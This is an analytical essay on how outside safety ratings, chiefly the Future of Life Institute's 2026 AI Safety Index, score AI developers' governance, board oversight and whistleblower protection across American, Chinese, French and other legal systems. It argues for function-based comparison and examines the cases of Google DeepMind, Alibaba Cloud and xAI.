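# Scoring AI developers' governance and whistleblower protection across legal and political systems

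## What safety ratings ask about governance and whistleblowing

A safety rating is a published assessment in which an outside body grades AI developers on their safety practices. The raters are mostly nonprofit groups and university researchers. They collect companies' disclosures about testing, security and management, along with news reports and sometimes questionnaire answers, and convert them into letter grades or percentages. Each scored question is called an item. Many items concern AI models, such as whether outside experts tested a model before its release. Others concern the company itself, such as who can stop a risky launch and what happens to an employee who reports a danger.

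*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists several groups that can use such assessments. Regulators can check a company's documents against legal requirements and find gaps in the rules. Investors can gauge their exposure to AI risks, and businesses that build products on another firm's model can learn what liabilities they might inherit. Campaigners can use the results to press for regulation. Developers can identify specific practices they lack, which a competitor may already have adopted. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises business readers to use the grades more as a benchmark of how vendors govern themselves than as a way to rank products.

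Ratings differ in what they count as evidence. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, assessed only safety frameworks, the policies in which companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit working to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also considers research output and public conduct, among other things, and ranks Google DeepMind well above Meta. The two results are compatible because the raters asked different questions and examined different material.

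*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) places these ratings in a longer tradition of scoring companies to make them more accountable, and notes that all of them are limited by the lack of transparency about internal practices. For example, a rater can read a company's policy on reporting dangers but can seldom find out whether staff trust it.

### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

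The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, is one of the broadest ratings. It covers nine companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI are American, and Google DeepMind is the AI unit of an American group. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French. The institute chose them mainly for their models' capabilities, but it also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, so the same questions have to work for companies under several legal systems.

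The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future systems), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Institute staff collected evidence, most of it public, up to 3 June 2026. They also sent every company a survey with sixteen questions about whistleblowing policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, though Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions.

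Seven outside reviewers then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain they covered. Each reviewer decided how much a company's legal structure should count relative to its treatment of whistleblowers, because the institute set no fixed weights and the reviewers did not grade indicators individually. The institute publishes the average grade and keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Readers therefore cannot work out how much of a company's governance grade comes from its legal structure.

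The panel's composition also matters. Most of the seven reviewers are professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance. One, Yi Zeng of Renmin University, works in China, and none works in the European Union. None lists company law as a field in the biographies the institute published. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to look at the evidence behind a grade, which is fairly easy because the institute publishes the grading sheets its reviewers used.

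Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Tegmark is not a neutral source, but five of the nine companies replied, which suggests that some developers care how they are rated.

### The four governance indicators

The governance and accountability domain covers whether a company's structure and daily operations make it answerable for the effects of its AI systems. One of its four indicators concerns the company's legal form, and three concern whistleblowing.

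Understanding the indicator on legal form, "company structure and mandate", requires some knowledge of company law. A company's shares usually give shareholders a claim on its profits and a vote on who sits on its board. The board's members, called directors, are legally responsible for managing the company or supervising the people who do. Their main duties to the company are to act with care and to put its interests ahead of their own. American lawyers call the second duty, and often both, fiduciary duties. Countries differ on how far directors may or must consider anyone besides the shareholders.

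The Future of Life Institute asks whether a company's legal structure, ownership and directors' duties allow it to put safety ahead of short-term financial pressure. It gives credit for legally binding mechanisms, such as limits on what investors can earn, governing bodies with real powers, and status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), an American for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. It reasons that a conventional for-profit structure may legally compel managers to favour shareholders' returns even when the company's activities endanger society. A binding commitment to safety could override that pressure when a rival is about to release a stronger model.

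The evidence under this indicator is very uneven. Anthropic's long entry describes a PBC registered in Delaware and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five members have no financial stake in the company and can select a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. OpenAI's entry is even longer and describes its change from a nonprofit to a PBC controlled by a nonprofit foundation. xAI's entry says the company became a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, gave up that status in May 2024, and was acquired by SpaceX in February 2026. The institute wrote "For-profit company" for the other six companies, adding that Google DeepMind is part of Google.

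Those six entries omit who holds the shares, what the board can do and what purpose the company's founding documents set. A reviewer who relied on them could not tell whether Mistral or Alibaba Cloud had any other constraint on its managers. Google DeepMind's entry also raises the issue of corporate groups. A subsidiary is a company controlled by another company, its parent, which usually holds most of the voting shares. The subsidiary remains a separate legal person and may have its own directors, even where the parent makes the important decisions.

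The remaining indicators deal with people who report wrongdoing or danger. These people mainly fear retaliation, which means punishment for reporting. It can be dismissal, demotion, harassment or something subtler, such as a stalled career.

Whistleblowing policy transparency measures how much of a company's whistleblowing policy outsiders can read without a login or payment. Companies that disclose nothing rank lowest, followed by those that publish fragments and then those that publish the full policy. The institute gives further credit if the published policy does not depend on internal documents outsiders cannot see, or if the company reports how many concerns staff raised and what came of them. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a published whistleblowing policy.

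Whistleblowing policy quality covers who the policy protects, where they can report, and how the company investigates. The institute's staff scored it on 29 sub-indicators, drawn from international standards with some additions specific to AI. Because they used survey answers as well as public documents, a company can score well on quality while keeping its policy private, as Google DeepMind did.

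Finally, reporting culture and track record covers a company's conduct rather than its documents. The evidence includes known cases of retaliation, resignations over safety, leaks, and what leaders have said about internal critics. It also includes non-disparagement agreements, in which a person promises not to criticise a company, often as a condition of severance pay. In the most prominent example, Meta accused Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, of breaking such an agreement by publishing a memoir, and obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company. Each breach could cost her $50,000.

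### The scale and the grades

Reviewers assigned letter grades using a short description of each. An A requires clear and enforceable accountability at every level of the company, with strong legal, oversight and whistleblowing systems. A B means the company has defined roles and measures, with only minor gaps in enforcement or openness. A C means it has basic mechanisms that are unclear or that it applies unevenly. A D means it has vague roles and few ways to report a problem. An F means it has no credible system of accountability, or has one in name only.

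| Company | Legal structure, as the institute recorded it | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC with a trust that selects directors | B |
| OpenAI | PBC under the control of a nonprofit foundation | C |
| Google DeepMind | For-profit company, part of Google | C- |
| Meta | For-profit company | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit company | D- |
| Z.ai | For-profit company | F |
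| xAI | Former Nevada benefit corporation, acquired by SpaceX | F |
| DeepSeek | For-profit company | F |
| Mistral | For-profit company | F |

The four failing firms are American (xAI), Chinese (Z.ai and DeepSeek) and French (Mistral), so being based in the United States does not guarantee a pass. The two highest grades went to the two companies that are currently PBCs, which are also the two with published whistleblowing policies. Because the indicators have no weights or separate grades, nobody outside the panel can tell which of these facts contributed more to their grades.

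Conduct lowered some grades. Reviewers judged that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies, most sharply in Meta's case. Reviewers had little material on DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation. An F can therefore result from evidence of bad governance or from hardly any evidence at all.

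The Future of Life Institute recognizes that its comparisons could be unfair, so it gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain and warns that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators have different expectations. For governance, however, it tells reviewers only, in one sentence, that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially in AI safety. It does not cover Chinese boards, shareholders or directors' duties, and it provides no equivalent summary of French company law for Mistral.

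### Risk ownership and oversight

The index covers boards in another domain, safety frameworks. There the institute uses risk governance items that SaferAI developed, and its own reviewers do the grading. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), a scoring sheet from an earlier edition, lists twenty of these items. The first is risk ownership, which means that a particular person is responsible for each major risk. Two more cover procedures for deciding whether to go ahead with a model and for escalating incidents. Several concern independent oversight by an executive risk officer, an internal audit function, outside auditors, and a board committee that oversees risk decisions. The set also covers whether staff feel able to speak up, which overlaps with the whistleblowing indicators.

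An item about a board committee means different things in different countries. In a one-tier system, which is usual in the United States and Britain, a company has a single board that can include both senior managers and outside directors. In a two-tier system, which large German companies use, a management board runs the company and a separate supervisory board monitors it. Some supervisory boards can appoint and dismiss the managers, while others can do little more than inspect and object. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows for this variety. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a developer may assign oversight to a committee of its management body "in its supervisory function" or to one or more suitable independent bodies.

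Few companies have the full set of arrangements that SaferAI looks for. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks, the median for risk governance was 20%, and the median for having an executive risk officer was zero. The only company with a formal risk committee of managers was G42, from the United Arab Emirates, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. The scores reflect only what the frameworks contain, so a company with a capable committee that its framework omits would get no credit for it. The July 2026 index has a similar limitation. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have published no framework of their own, and their entries under oversight read "Not applicable", which gave reviewers no information about any boards these companies have.

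SaferAI's scorers did accept some substitutes for what the criteria describe. Microsoft received 25% on the risk officer item for having a Chief Responsible AI Officer who might fill the same role, and Cohere received 25% for delegating authority over risk to its chief scientist. On some other criteria, a company could earn full marks by meeting the same objective another way, such as having outsiders carry out rigorous evaluations instead of doing them itself.

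That flexibility carries a risk, because any company with a poor grade has a reason to claim that it does things differently. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source developers. It argued that its customers can inspect its models and add their own safety controls, and that independent scrutiny of open models checks the power of a few closed companies. That may be true, but inspecting a model doesn't let customers overrule Mistral's managers, which is a board's job. A German supervisory board with the right to dismiss a company's managers would have a much stronger claim to be doing that job, even if the company had no trust, no PBC status and no executive with "risk" in their title. Raters will meet both kinds of claim, often with little evidence, and must decide what to do when a company lacks the arrangement that an item names but may have another that does the same job.

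## Finding what an item presupposes and restating it as a function

An item can favour one country's companies by naming an arrangement that only their laws provide, or by relying on evidence that only some countries produce in quantity. Raters can reword an item fairly easily, but missing evidence is harder to replace. Identifying which problem an item has helps raters decide what to accept as a substitute.

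### What the structure item assumes

The Future of Life Institute's indicator on company structure lists PBC status and capped equity, which limits what investors can earn, as examples of binding mechanisms. PBCs are formed under American state law, although a few other countries have similar forms. Capped equity is even rarer. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, but outsiders could not tell how high the cap was, and the company replaced the capped equity with ordinary shares in its 2025 restructuring.

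The indicator is based on the claim that for-profit law may compel managers to favour shareholders' returns. That claim holds less often than people tend to assume, even in the United States.

Delaware is the natural place to test the claim because many large American companies are registered there. Directors there owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and the courts treat the shareholders' long-term financial interest as the goal of an ordinary company. But judges rarely second-guess how directors pursue that goal. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interest, and a shareholder who sues must first overcome that presumption. Suppose a board delays a model's release for six months because testers found that it could help someone build a biological weapon. The directors can argue that a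 disaster would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and a court would very probably accept this.

The law is stricter in some situations. In *Revlon* (1986), Delaware's supreme court held that directors selling control of a company must seek the best price reasonably available. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a lower court struck down a plan by the two controlling shareholders of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, to protect its public-service culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. The judge would not accept a corporate purpose that openly set aside shareholders' financial interests.

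The directors of a conventional Delaware company can therefore put safety first in most decisions, as long as they can connect the decision to the company's long-term value. They would have trouble giving up profits permanently for the public's sake, or rejecting the highest bidder for the company because that bidder was careless about safety. PBC status removes much of that trouble, but it doesn't force directors to choose safety. They have wide discretion in balancing profit against the public benefit, and only shareholders can sue them over that balance.

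The claim is weaker elsewhere. Since 2019, French law has required managers to run a company in its own interest and to consider the social and environmental effects of its activities. In Germany, the management board of a stock corporation runs the business on its own responsibility, and lawyers generally take the company's interest to include its employees and the wider public as well as its shareholders. British directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, but also consider employees, the community and long-term consequences. In China, directors owe their duties to the company, and the revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, requires companies to consider employees, consumers and the public interest.

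None of these rules forces a company to be safe. Directors with a duty to consider the public interest can consider it and still release the model, and members of the public can seldom sue. But PBC status has a similar weakness. A rater who gives Anthropic credit for being a PBC, separately from any credit for its trust, should be able to explain why Mistral gets none for the latitude that ordinary French law gives its managers.

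The stronger pressure often comes from owners who can replace directors or withhold money, whatever the law says about directors' duties. The indicator presupposes that these owners want quick returns, but some do not. The law professor Jeffrey Gordon argues that long-standing family owners and large institutional investors now form a significant group of shareholders who value stability as well as efficiency. Few AI startups have such owners, but a rater still needs to know who a company's shareholders are before assuming what they will demand.

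The structure item can then be restated as a question about any company. Can the people who run it put safety ahead of short-term profit without its owners successfully suing or replacing them?

The grading sheet's entry "For-profit company" doesn't help answer this question. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so outside investors cannot remove him. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund with the same founder. Chinese state-backed funds have invested in Z.ai, Mistral's largest outside backers include the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, and Alibaba Cloud belongs to a listed group. Managers at these five companies face very different pressures and work under several different bodies of company law.

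A label such as "benefit corporation" can be just as uninformative. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI once had a charter committing it to "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The company dropped its benefit status but was still claiming it in court a year later.

### Items with international origins

The Future of Life Institute derived the items on the quality of whistleblowing policies from ISO 37002, a 2021 guideline on whistleblowing systems from the Geneva-based International Organization for Standardization, from guidelines by the Paris-based International Chamber of Commerce, and from the EU Whistleblowing Directive of 2019. Critics sometimes complain that governance items are all Anglo-American, but these items are not. Of the 29 sub-indicators, 25 cover general matters such as confidentiality and investigation, and the institute added four on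 AI safety.

None of these sources supplies the whole list. In a July 2025 scoring sheet, the Future of Life Institute applied the general items to ISO 37002, which it labelled the "gold standard". The standard averaged 8.35 out of 10, so a company could follow it closely and still lose marks. It scored only 3 for protecting people who go to the media after other channels fail, and 4 for giving them a right to appeal against the outcome of an investigation.

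The 2026 scores also contradict the idea that the list favours American companies because of its origins. One sub-indicator covers written acknowledgement of a report within seven days, and another covers feedback within three months. Both deadlines match those in the EU Directive. OpenAI scored 10 on each and Mistral scored 0, although French law already imposes these deadlines on employers of Mistral's size.

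This odd result comes from the way the institute scores, which gives 0 where it has no information. Several items also begin with "Policy must" or "Policy should". They presuppose that protection comes from a document the company wrote, so they give no credit for protection from a statute. A written promise matters a great deal in the United States, where most private employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason. It matters less where labour law already restricts dismissal, although staff still need to know their rights. The function is to keep a person who reports a danger from suffering for it, and both a policy and a statute can serve it.

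A revision to one AI item has already removed a national assumption. The July 2025 version covered whether companies protected reports to dedicated AI safety bodies, with the British and American government institutes as examples. The 2026 version refers to external AI safety bodies and regulators in general, so a report to a Chinese or French authority could count. Another item covers protection for people who report violations of a company's safety framework. Its examples are Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, but it also includes public commitments and internal safety policies, which companies without a framework may have.

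Items about responsibility for risk also have wide support. The EU's code of practice asks developers to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level of the organisation. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have signed a Chinese commitments framework that asks each company to designate a leader for AI safety and set up specialised teams. These documents show that naming a responsible person is not only an American idea, though neither proves that anyone has the authority to stop a release.

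The indicator on reporting culture and track record has a more serious problem, because evidence of retaliation or suppressed dissent reaches the public mainly through journalists, courts and former employees who can speak freely. The Future of Life Institute's entry for Google DeepMind, for example, includes two claims before British employment tribunals, one of which a judge dismissed, and a complaint in an American federal court. Its entries for OpenAI and xAI rely on newspaper reports of a dismissal and a leak. The institute found no public record of such incidents for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

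DeepSeek's blank record could mean that its staff have nothing to complain about or that they have nowhere safe to complain. Censorship can't be the whole explanation for blank records, because Mistral's is also blank and France has an independent press and labour courts. Mistral's record may be blank partly because the company is much younger and smaller than Google. Whatever the reason, a rater who simply counts incidents will tend to penalise companies in places where people can make incidents public.

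Part of the indicator avoids this difficulty. The institute's best-practice notes include an anonymised survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company can commission such a survey in any country, provided an outside body runs it and staff trust the promise of anonymity.

### Comparing by function

Comparative lawyers have long had to compare institutions that look nothing alike. *The Functional Method of Comparative Law* (Michaels, 2006) gives an example of functional equivalence in which California required a French company to buy workers' compensation insurance from a Californian insurer. A state appeals court excused the company because its French policy served the rule's purpose, which was to ensure that a solvent insurer covered employers adequately. Under literal scoring, the company would have failed because its insurer was not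 Californian.

The best-known account of the method is in a textbook by the German scholars Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz. Zweigert called functionality "the basic methodological principle of all comparative law". A researcher starts with a practical problem and asks how each legal system deals with it. The answers are comparable because they address the same problem, even if lawyers in the two countries classify them differently. For example, New Zealand compensates people injured in car accidents through public insurance, while England relies heavily on lawsuits against careless drivers. A researcher who searched New Zealand law for the English lawsuit could conclude that accident victims had no remedy, but would find the insurance scheme by asking how victims get paid.

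Treaty makers and courts use the same approach. The OECD's convention on corruption requires countries to adopt functionally equivalent measures, which need not be identical. A trade dispute over Japanese semiconductors is even more like the problem of rating Chinese developers. Japan argued that its government had only monitored exporters, not restricted them. An international trade panel disagreed because, as Michaels explains, Japanese companies treated the measures as binding even though they formally were not.

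The Future of Life Institute describes a similar situation in China, where technical standards for generative AI are voluntary on paper, but regulators refer to them when they judge whether a company has met its binding duties. A rater who ignored every voluntary standard would miss some of the strongest constraints on these companies, but it would also be wrong to count them all as law, since many policy documents and drafts carry no penalty.

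Scholars of company law draw a related distinction. Gilson (2001), in *Globalizing Corporate Governance*, asked whether countries' systems were converging in form or in function. *Convergence of Corporate Governance*, a later review, defines convergence in form as legal frameworks and institutions becoming more alike. In convergence in function, countries keep different rules and institutions but achieve the same thing with them, such as holding managers accountable. An American board might dismiss a failing chief executive, while a German company's supervisory board or a Japanese company's main bank might bring about the same departure.

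The distinction is a reason not to treat the spread of PBCs and trusts as the only sign of progress. It doesn't show that two systems have reached the same result, which raters have to establish for each company. Evidence about how companies replace failing executives does little to show whether anyone could stop a dangerous but profitable model.

### Objections to functional scoring

Brand argues in *Conceptual Comparisons* that functionalism dominates comparative law for lack of alternatives, not because it suits the work particularly well. Raters do have an alternative in literal scoring, which is quick, and two people who apply it to the same documents will usually agree. Functional scoring requires more judgement, so it has to be accurate enough to justify the extra work and disagreement.

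Much of the disagreement will be about which function to choose. Michaels asks how anyone can know that the function of accident law is to compensate victims, when it might equally be to deter carelessness or to express a society's values. Raters of AI developers have the same difficulty. Germany's legislators did not design supervisory boards to prevent AI disasters, and many of the employees who elect members to them care mainly about jobs and pay.

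Michaels replies that a function is an interpretation, and that a researcher has to make it plausible but doesn't have to prove it is the law's true purpose. Raters should therefore publish the function before they look at any company's arrangements. Otherwise they could adjust it to fit a company they already admire.

An institution also usually serves several functions. Accident insurance and accident lawsuits are equivalent as ways of compensating victims, but they have different effects on how carefully people drive. Zuckerberg's control of Meta lets him ignore investors who want faster returns, which is part of what a mission lock is for. But it also weakens board oversight, because no one can outvote him if he ignores a safety warning. A rater should therefore credit an arrangement only for the function being examined, and check whether it damages another.

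Two ways of reporting misconduct can also produce similar results but leave the person who reports it much better or worse off. The Future of Life Institute describes the case of a woman at Alibaba who said that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her. When her internal complaints brought no result, she went public in August 2021. Her post spread widely, and Alibaba fired the manager, which a good reporting channel could also have achieved. But Alibaba later dismissed her too, along with ten colleagues who had publicised the case internally. A protected channel is supposed to prevent such dismissals, so a rater who asks only whether the information came out has described the function too narrowly.

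Michaels argues that problems of this kind limit what the method can do. If two institutions are equivalent in respect of a function, that function cannot show which is better. Ranking them requires another criterion, such as cost or side effects, and a practical judgement. Raters, who have to produce grades, can therefore use the function to decide which arrangements to compare, but they need separate criteria to decide how much credit each deserves.

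Finally, functionalists can be too ready to find what they are looking for. Zweigert advised researchers who found no equivalent in a foreign system to check whether they had phrased the question in purely functional terms and searched widely enough. Critics object that researchers should try to disprove a hypothesis instead of collecting support for it. The risk of accepting a false equivalent is greater in a rating, because companies have an interest in proposing equivalents.

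Zweigert's advice is still a useful reminder to search properly before recording a zero, but scorers should not presume that every company has an equivalent somewhere. *The functional and the dysfunctional in the comparative method of law*, which defends the orthodox method, accepts that the method can identify differences as well as similarities. A scorer can therefore legitimately find that a company has nothing that performs the function.

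### Five tests for a proposed equivalent

A rater can examine any proposed equivalent by asking five questions.

1. Which failure does it prevent? China requires security assessments before companies offer some generative AI services to the public. However, the Future of Life Institute reports that no binding national rule there explicitly addresses the extreme risks of frontier AI. The assessments may be a real check on unlawful content without being a check on catastrophic risk.
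2. Who holds the power, and what can they do with it? OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse the leadership's decision.
3. What information reaches them? Overseers who see only a summary by the team that wants to release a model may never learn what its testers found.
4. Can the people they check remove them? OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. He returned within days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Formal independence is worth less if the overseers can't survive using it.
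5. What evidence shows that they have used the power? Minutes, a delayed release or a decision that changed after an objection would all help. A power may also deter managers without anyone using it, but this is hard to distinguish from a power that exists only on paper.

The first test determines whether an arrangement is relevant to the item. The other four measure its strength, in keeping with Michaels's point that evaluation needs its own criteria.

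The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind's safety framework names no board risk or audit committee, so the company would earn no credit if the item on board-level oversight of risk decisions were scored literally. But the company has internal councils, and version 2.0 of the framework assigned several of them, including the AGI Safety Council, to review and approve plans for responding to dangerous capabilities. The current version allows external release only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The question is whether these bodies could do the work of a board committee.

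The councils pass the first test. A board committee exists to stop managers from releasing a model despite evidence that it is too dangerous, and the councils deal with that same decision.

The framework's result on power is mixed. It makes release conditional on approval, which resembles a veto, but it does not identify who makes the final decision. The institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

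The councils are strongest on the information they receive. When a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, the reviewers get a safety case, which is a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release, and any important updates to it. Google has reporting channels elsewhere, but the framework doesn't mention any way for an employee who disputes the safety case to reach the reviewers.

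The comparison with a board fails on the fourth test. In 2025, Google DeepMind said that its AGI Safety Council was led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company and its chief AGI scientist. Senior insiders may understand the models better than outside directors would, and may well object to a bad decision. But they work for the organisation whose releases they review, and nothing in the institute's account suggests that they have special protection from dismissal.

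The institute's entries on decision-making and oversight don't record any release that a council blocked or delayed. The councils may have blocked or delayed one privately, and the company could show this by publishing an example.

On this evidence, the councils provide serious internal review, and Google DeepMind should get credit for them under items on decision procedures. They are not equivalent to board oversight, because the company has not shown that they can overrule its executives or that the executives cannot remove them. A supervisory board with power to dismiss the managers would do much better on the second and fourth tests. A rater would still need to find out whether that board learns about dangerous models in time and whether it has ever acted on such information.

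The same approach produces a functional version of each main family of governance items. The last column gives examples of evidence for the fifth test.

| Item family | What items often name | Function to score | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board oversight | A board risk committee or an executive risk officer | People independent of management learn about serious risks in time and can overrule or replace managers who ignore them | Overseers delayed or changed a release |
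| Mission lock | PBC status, capped equity or a trust that selects directors | Owners and managers cannot easily abandon a public safety purpose when it becomes expensive, and someone can enforce it | The company gave up a profitable option to keep to its purpose |
| Whistleblower protection | A published policy with anonymous channels and a ban on retaliation | Staff can report a danger to someone able to act on it without losing their jobs, money or liberty | Reports led to changes, and the people who made them kept their positions |
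| Safety-team independence | A dedicated safety team with a senior head | People who assess a model can report unwelcome findings to decision-makers without product managers suppressing the findings or punishing them | An unfavourable assessment reached decision-makers and affected a release |

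## Choosing whether to score the subsidiary, the parent or the group

Google DeepMind has safety councils, but it answers to Google, which belongs to Alphabet, a listed holding company. If one rater scores the councils and another scores Alphabet's board, they could give the same developer different grades for oversight, even if both use accurate evidence.

The choice matters because a parent may be able to overrule a safety board inside its subsidiary. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares can normally replace its directors whenever it likes. Delaware's courts also expect the directors of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary to run it in the parent's interest. In Britain, directors owe their duties to the subsidiary itself, but the parent can still vote them out. In Germany, a parent can give binding instructions to the managers of an ordinary private company, but the management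 board of a stock corporation can refuse them unless the two companies have signed a control agreement.

Raters can also make the opposite mistake and credit a unit with everything its group has. Groups usually write their codes of conduct to address bribery, harassment and insider trading, and a code may protect staff well on those subjects without mentioning AI. The Future of Life Institute grades Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, but the columns in its table of whistleblowing scores are headed "Google" and "Alibaba". Scoring a unit on its group's policies is reasonable where the unit's staff depend on the group's channels, but raters need a rule for deciding when they do.

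### Google DeepMind's bid for autonomy

When Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never named. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the founders, has since described a plan for a "global interest company" with a board of trustees separate from the directors who ran the business. The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control very powerful AI.

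Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021. It gave no detailed public explanation, but money probably played a large part. Alphabet had covered DeepMind's losses for years and written off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt in 2019, so the founders had little to bargain with. Singh reports that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

DeepMind is now even harder to separate from its parent. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Staff on both sides of the Atlantic build the Gemini models, and some of these staff work for Google itself. A rater who scored only the original British company would leave out many of the people who train the models.

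Several people could halt a Gemini release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, could presumably hold a model back. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, could overrule him, and Alphabet's board could overrule or replace Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes and could change the board. Their power all comes from seniority or shares, and no public document gives a body outside that chain of command the job of stopping a dangerous model. This is why the Future of Life Institute recommends that the company establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer.

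### Alibaba Cloud and a code from 2014

The Future of Life Institute found no published whistleblowing policy for Alibaba Cloud, so it scored the company from Alibaba Group's code of ethics. The code directs employees to report breaches of the law, the code or group policies to a compliance officer, and forbids retaliation. The institute links to a filing with the American securities regulator. The number in the link's address dates the filing to 2014, the year Alibaba listed in New York and nine years before it released its first Qwen models, which the index covers.

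A rater should not assume that an old code is still in force. This one also refers to separate whistleblower procedures that the group updates from time to time, so it was never the whole policy. Foreign companies listed in the United States must report on their codes of ethics every year, including certain amendments, so the latest annual report is the best place to start. The rater should then ask Alibaba for the current procedures and find out whether they apply to the people who train Qwen.

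Other group arrangements may matter more than the code. Alibaba Group is a Cayman Islands company in which a partnership of senior managers can nominate a majority of the directors. In 2022 the group created a technology ethics committee with outside expert advisers. Neither fact appears in the index's entry on Alibaba Cloud's legal structure. The committee could be important evidence if it reviews models before release rather than only publishing principles.

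The boundary between the cloud business and the rest of the group has also moved. In March 2023 Alibaba announced it would split into six business groups, most of them free to raise their own capital, and it later planned to spin off the cloud business completely. It cancelled the spin-off that November, citing American restrictions on chip exports. By then Eddie Wu had become chief executive of both the group and the cloud business. Safety work also crosses the boundary, according to the Future of Life Institute, which describes a two-layered strategy involving both the Qwen team and Alibaba's security team.

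### xAI after the SpaceX acquisition

Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Musk has long mixed his companies' interests. xAI had bought the social platform X in March 2025, and Tesla, Musk's car company, had recently invested $2 billion in xAI.

It is not entirely clear which legal entity now develops Grok, xAI's model. China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) quotes Musk's statement of 6 May that xAI "will be dissolved as a separate company" and become SpaceXAI. dev.ua's *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI* treats this as already done. But xAI (2026) issued a new safety framework, effective 30 June, in the name of xAI LLC. A business can lose its separate management and brand while still existing as a legal entity, so a rater should check the company register before relying on either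 news report.

The board is easier to identify. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed as the company prepared to go public, describes an eight-member board with Musk as chairman. One class of shares elects just over half of the directors, and Musk was to hold about 92% of that class and 82% of all votes. Only holders of that class can remove him from the board, so in practice nobody can remove him without his consent.

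SpaceX counts five of the eight directors as independent under stock exchange rules. One of them, Donald Harrison, is a senior executive at Google, which competes with xAI. The exchange's test is based on a director's ties to the company, so passing it is little evidence of whether a director would challenge a risky release. SpaceX plans one committee for auditing and another for pay and nominations. The bylaws allow others, but the filing does not describe one for AI safety. The board oversees the most significant risks across the business, while managers assess and handle them.

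Outside shareholders have little say at SpaceX. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected in a letter to SpaceX that Musk's extra voting rights have no end date, and said that such rights should lapse within seven years unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. SpaceX has also opted into Texas rules that restrict shareholder proposals. Musk's control has the same mixed effects on safety as Zuckerberg's control of Meta.

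xAI's staff may also have gained a new code. SpaceX's *Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2026) took effect on 11 June, the day on which SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) appeared. It prohibits retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline that an outside firm answers, and preserves employees' right to contact government agencies.

The safety framework, by contrast, is still xAI's own. In an earlier version, xAI (2025) stated that the framework complied with California's frontier AI law. Under the new version, xAI will release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it assigns named risks to "risk owners". The passage on accepting risk mentions a "final decision" but does not identify who makes it.

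The Future of Life Institute's whistleblowing scores for xAI predate both documents. They are based on a survey that xAI answered in 2025, when it still had its own board. A rater updating the grade would need to replace that evidence and could not assume that xAI's 2025 promises bind SpaceX.

### Three rules for group evidence

Raters could handle these cases consistently by adopting three rules.

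1. Score the entity that controls training and release.
2. Credit a group policy only if it covers the unit's staff and AI risks.
3. Record separately any power that the parent can revoke.

California's frontier AI law is a precedent for the rule on control. It applies to whoever trained the model, and the revenue of affiliated companies counts toward the size threshold for the strictest duties.

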